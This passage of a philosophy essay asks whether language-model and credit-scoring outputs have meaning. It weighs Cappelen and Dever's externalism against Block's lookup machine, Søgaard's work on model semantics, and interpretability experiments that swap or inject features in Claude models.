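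Another objection is that users are only pretending that ChatGPT's answers mean something, as children pretend that a doll is hungry. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can stop pretending and can choose what to pretend, but ChatGPT's users don't seem able to do either. For example, a reader can't easily take its answer about Paris to be about Rome. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people also can't help reading the sentence in an ant's trail.

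Critics also argue that a language model is *just* a program for predicting text. Gary Marcus calls language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful critic would claim that text prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever say that nobody knows how to show this, and that a critic who leaves understanding and answering off the list of things to explain has assumed that the model doesn't do them.

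Cappelen and Dever treat the models' mistakes in a similar way. ChatGPT sometimes invents facts and can fail at simple planning, but children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, and nobody concludes from this that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds, since humans have forgotten what happened 742 days ago. This shows that something with a mind can make mistakes, but some kinds of mistake may still be evidence against having one. If a student answers "What is 17 × 6?" correctly but fails when the teacher writes "seventeen times six", the teacher may suspect that he memorised the answer.

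The most serious difficulty is that the connections can support opposite conclusions. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has intentions because it answers questions, and answering is an action. Someone who is confident that ChatGPT has no intentions can agree that actions require intentions and conclude that it doesn't answer questions in the ordinary sense. The argument that model outputs are meaningless because models lack intentions takes roughly this form. Neither side can refute the other by appealing to the link between actions and intentions, so the dispute returns to whether it was more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that it lacks intentions.

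The length of the chain matters too. Suppose it has seven links and each is 95 per cent probable given that the earlier ones hold. All seven then hold with a probability of

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

which is high, but much lower than for any one link. Cappelen and Dever would say that this treats the chain as weaker than it is, because the parts support one another. We have a better case for beliefs in something that acts, and a better case for actions in something that has reasons. This is true of people, where the evidence comes from many sources, such as faces, movements and habits over many years. For ChatGPT, nearly all the evidence is text, and if the text can mislead us about its beliefs, it can mislead us about its intentions for the same reason.

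It isn't clear why the starting observation wouldn't also apply to simple devices, since people say that a coffee machine is telling them it needs water. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the link to knowledge requires answering a variety of questions on a topic, which the machine doesn't do. That seems right, but the same reply excludes SmartCredit, which only scores applicants. *Going Whole Hog* therefore gives some support to the assumption that chatbots produce meaningful sentences, but almost none to the assumption that a credit-scoring network does. Even for chatbots, it argues that the words are meaningful without saying which facts give them their meanings, so a theorist would still need the kind of account that Cappelen and Dever were looking for in the earlier book.

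### Whether the details of the computation matter

Both books discourage looking for content inside the network. *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, Mścisławski's review of the 2021 book, describes it as extending from Kripke's work to a critical analysis of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. They also argue that *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a network computes and how, can't help us discover a language model's mental states. In *Philosophy of AI*, an online list of his work, Cappelen announces a further paper with Dever, "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs".

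An older thought experiment by Ned Block makes it hard to believe that inner workings never matter. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one. Its answers about Paris would be as good as ChatGPT's. Yet most people feel that such a machine doesn't understand the questions, and since its behaviour is faultless, they must be judging it by its inner workings. Cappelen and Dever could reply that nobody could build the machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but that reply is itself a claim about what is inside real systems.

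Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most language models are too small to store more than a small fraction of the text they learn from, so they can't predict it all by repeating what they remember. They have to guess the missing words some other way, and Søgaard thinks this requires some grasp of how things are related. For example, to work out that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a system needs something that connects cars with vehicles.

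Søgaard divides existing views by whether they allow language models *inferential semantics* (how pieces of text relate to each other) and *referential semantics* (how text relates to the world). He places Cappelen and Dever among those who think that models refer because they belong to the right chains of communication. Others think that models refer because their internal states are structured like the things they represent. Søgaard thinks both matter. Names may refer mainly through chains of use, and colour words mainly through internal structure, since the relations among a model's states for red, orange and blue can resemble the relations among the colours.

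Søgaard's evidence for internal structure includes translation without a dictionary. A model represents each word as a vector, or a point in space. If "dog" is near "cat" and far from "car" in a space for English words, "Hund" will tend to be near "Katze" and far from "Auto" in one for German. When the two arrangements are similar enough, a program can rotate one to fit the other and match the words without being given any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate within each language.

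The inference isn't quite secure, because the match is between two sets of representations that both come from text, and representations can match even when what they describe doesn't exist. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing *weak* referential semantics, a relation to some representation of the world, from *strong* referential semantics, a relation to the world itself. He claims direct empirical support only for the weak kind.

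Søgaard has a better argument against views that explain content only by factors outside the network. A network's connections start as random numbers, and two networks trained on the same data from different starting numbers can end up working differently. A theory based only on the data and the people involved would have to assign the same content to both networks' outputs. He leaves open whether externalists need to explain the difference. They may reply that two pupils of the same teacher can learn the same word and still differ in how well they apply it.

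### Changing a state to see what happens

Earlier studies often used a *probe*, a small program used to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can read the position on an Othello board from a model's activity, the activity carries information about the position, but the model may not use that information. A thermometer in a car's glovebox carries information about the temperature without affecting how the car runs. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

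In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The right answer is Austin. A model might have learned to print "Austin" whenever "capital" and "Dallas" occur together, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

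The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular subject, and found some that they labelled "Texas". They then suppressed these and added features for California, taken from the model's activity on another prompt. In simplified form, if h is the list of numbers at some point in the network, and t and c are the patterns for Texas and California, the change is

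h′ = h − at + bc

where a and b set how strongly the researchers remove one pattern and add the other. If the model uses the state to find the capital, it should now print "Sacramento", although the sentence still mentions Dallas. It did. Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and the researchers got the expected results for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire as well.

Testing several replacements helps rule out the possibility that the intervention merely damaged the network. Damage might have stopped it printing "Austin", but would hardly have made it print the correct capital for each place. The features for places outside the United States had to be added more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less well into a computation about American states. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method of tracing computations gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter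 of the prompts they tried.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added patterns to a model's internal activity and asked the model about them. He made one pattern by recording the activity for a passage in capital letters and subtracting the activity for the same passage in ordinary type. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activity, added the pattern and asked whether it noticed anything. The model said it noticed what seemed to be an inserted thought related to the word "LOUD" or "SHOUTING".

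Across patterns for many different words, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the inserted one only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the most favourable place and strength. But in 100 control trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to have found anything. To check that the patterns didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also inserted them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model still answered no.

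These experiments are good evidence that the models use the states, but they don't determine what the states are about. The pattern that Lindsey got from capital letters might represent capital letters, loudness or emphasis in general. He chose it because of the letters, while the model's report mentioned loudness, and nothing in the procedure shows which is right. Similarly, the "Texas" features might be about the state of Texas, the word "Texas" or whatever people tend to write about when they mention Dallas. Replacing these features with the California ones could produce "Sacramento" on any of these readings.

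An externalist will say she expected this. In a version of Putnam's thought experiment, people on another planet write exactly the same texts as ours, but about a different place that they call Texas. A model trained there could have the same connections and features, and the swap would again produce "Sacramento". If its states are nevertheless about the other place, no experiment on the network could reveal this. The experiments identify which part of the network does the representing, but not which place it represents.

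A defender of internal evidence can accept the point about the two planets and still think that the experiments tell us something about content. They rule out some candidates. If the features had represented only that "Dallas" occurs in the sentence, we would have no reason to expect that changing them would produce the capitals of other places. Internal evidence also helps to explain mistakes. If the model printed "Oklahoma City", researchers could check which state's features had been active. Active Oklahoma features would mean that the model had put Dallas in the wrong state, while active Texas features would mean that it had the wrong capital for Texas. The training history is the same in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish the two errors.

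Suppose engineers run a similar experiment on SmartCredit. They find a pattern in its activity that occurs when the applicant is a freelancer, and they take 1,000 freelancers who have repaid all their loans. When they replace the pattern with the one for salaried employees and leave everything else alone, the average score rises from 540 to 630. As a control, they add a random pattern of the same size, and the average rises by only 2 points. They can then be fairly sure that SmartCredit marks freelancers down for being freelancers.

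Lucie could use this result whether or not the score of 550 has content. If the score is only evidence, the experiment shows one reason it is poor evidence about freelancers. If the score means "high risk", the experiment helps explain why it is false of so many of them. But the experiment wouldn't show that the score means "high risk" rather than "high risk or freelance", because a network that represented the mixed property would respond the same way. Deciding between those meanings requires looking at what the assessors were trying to mark and what the bank uses the score for, as Cappelen and Dever recommend.

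Their claim that content isn't in the details of the computation is therefore right if it means that those details can't fix an output's content by themselves, but too strong if it means that they never matter. Suppose two copies of the same program, trained on the same applicants from different random starts, both give Lucie a score of 550. An experiment might show that one relies on her debts and the other on the hours when she posts online. Both networks learned from the same labels and the bank uses their scores in the same way, so an externalist has reason to give the two scores the same content. But only one network based its score on something related to whether Lucie can repay a loan, and the bank could not have learned which one from the labels, the scores or the way it uses them.
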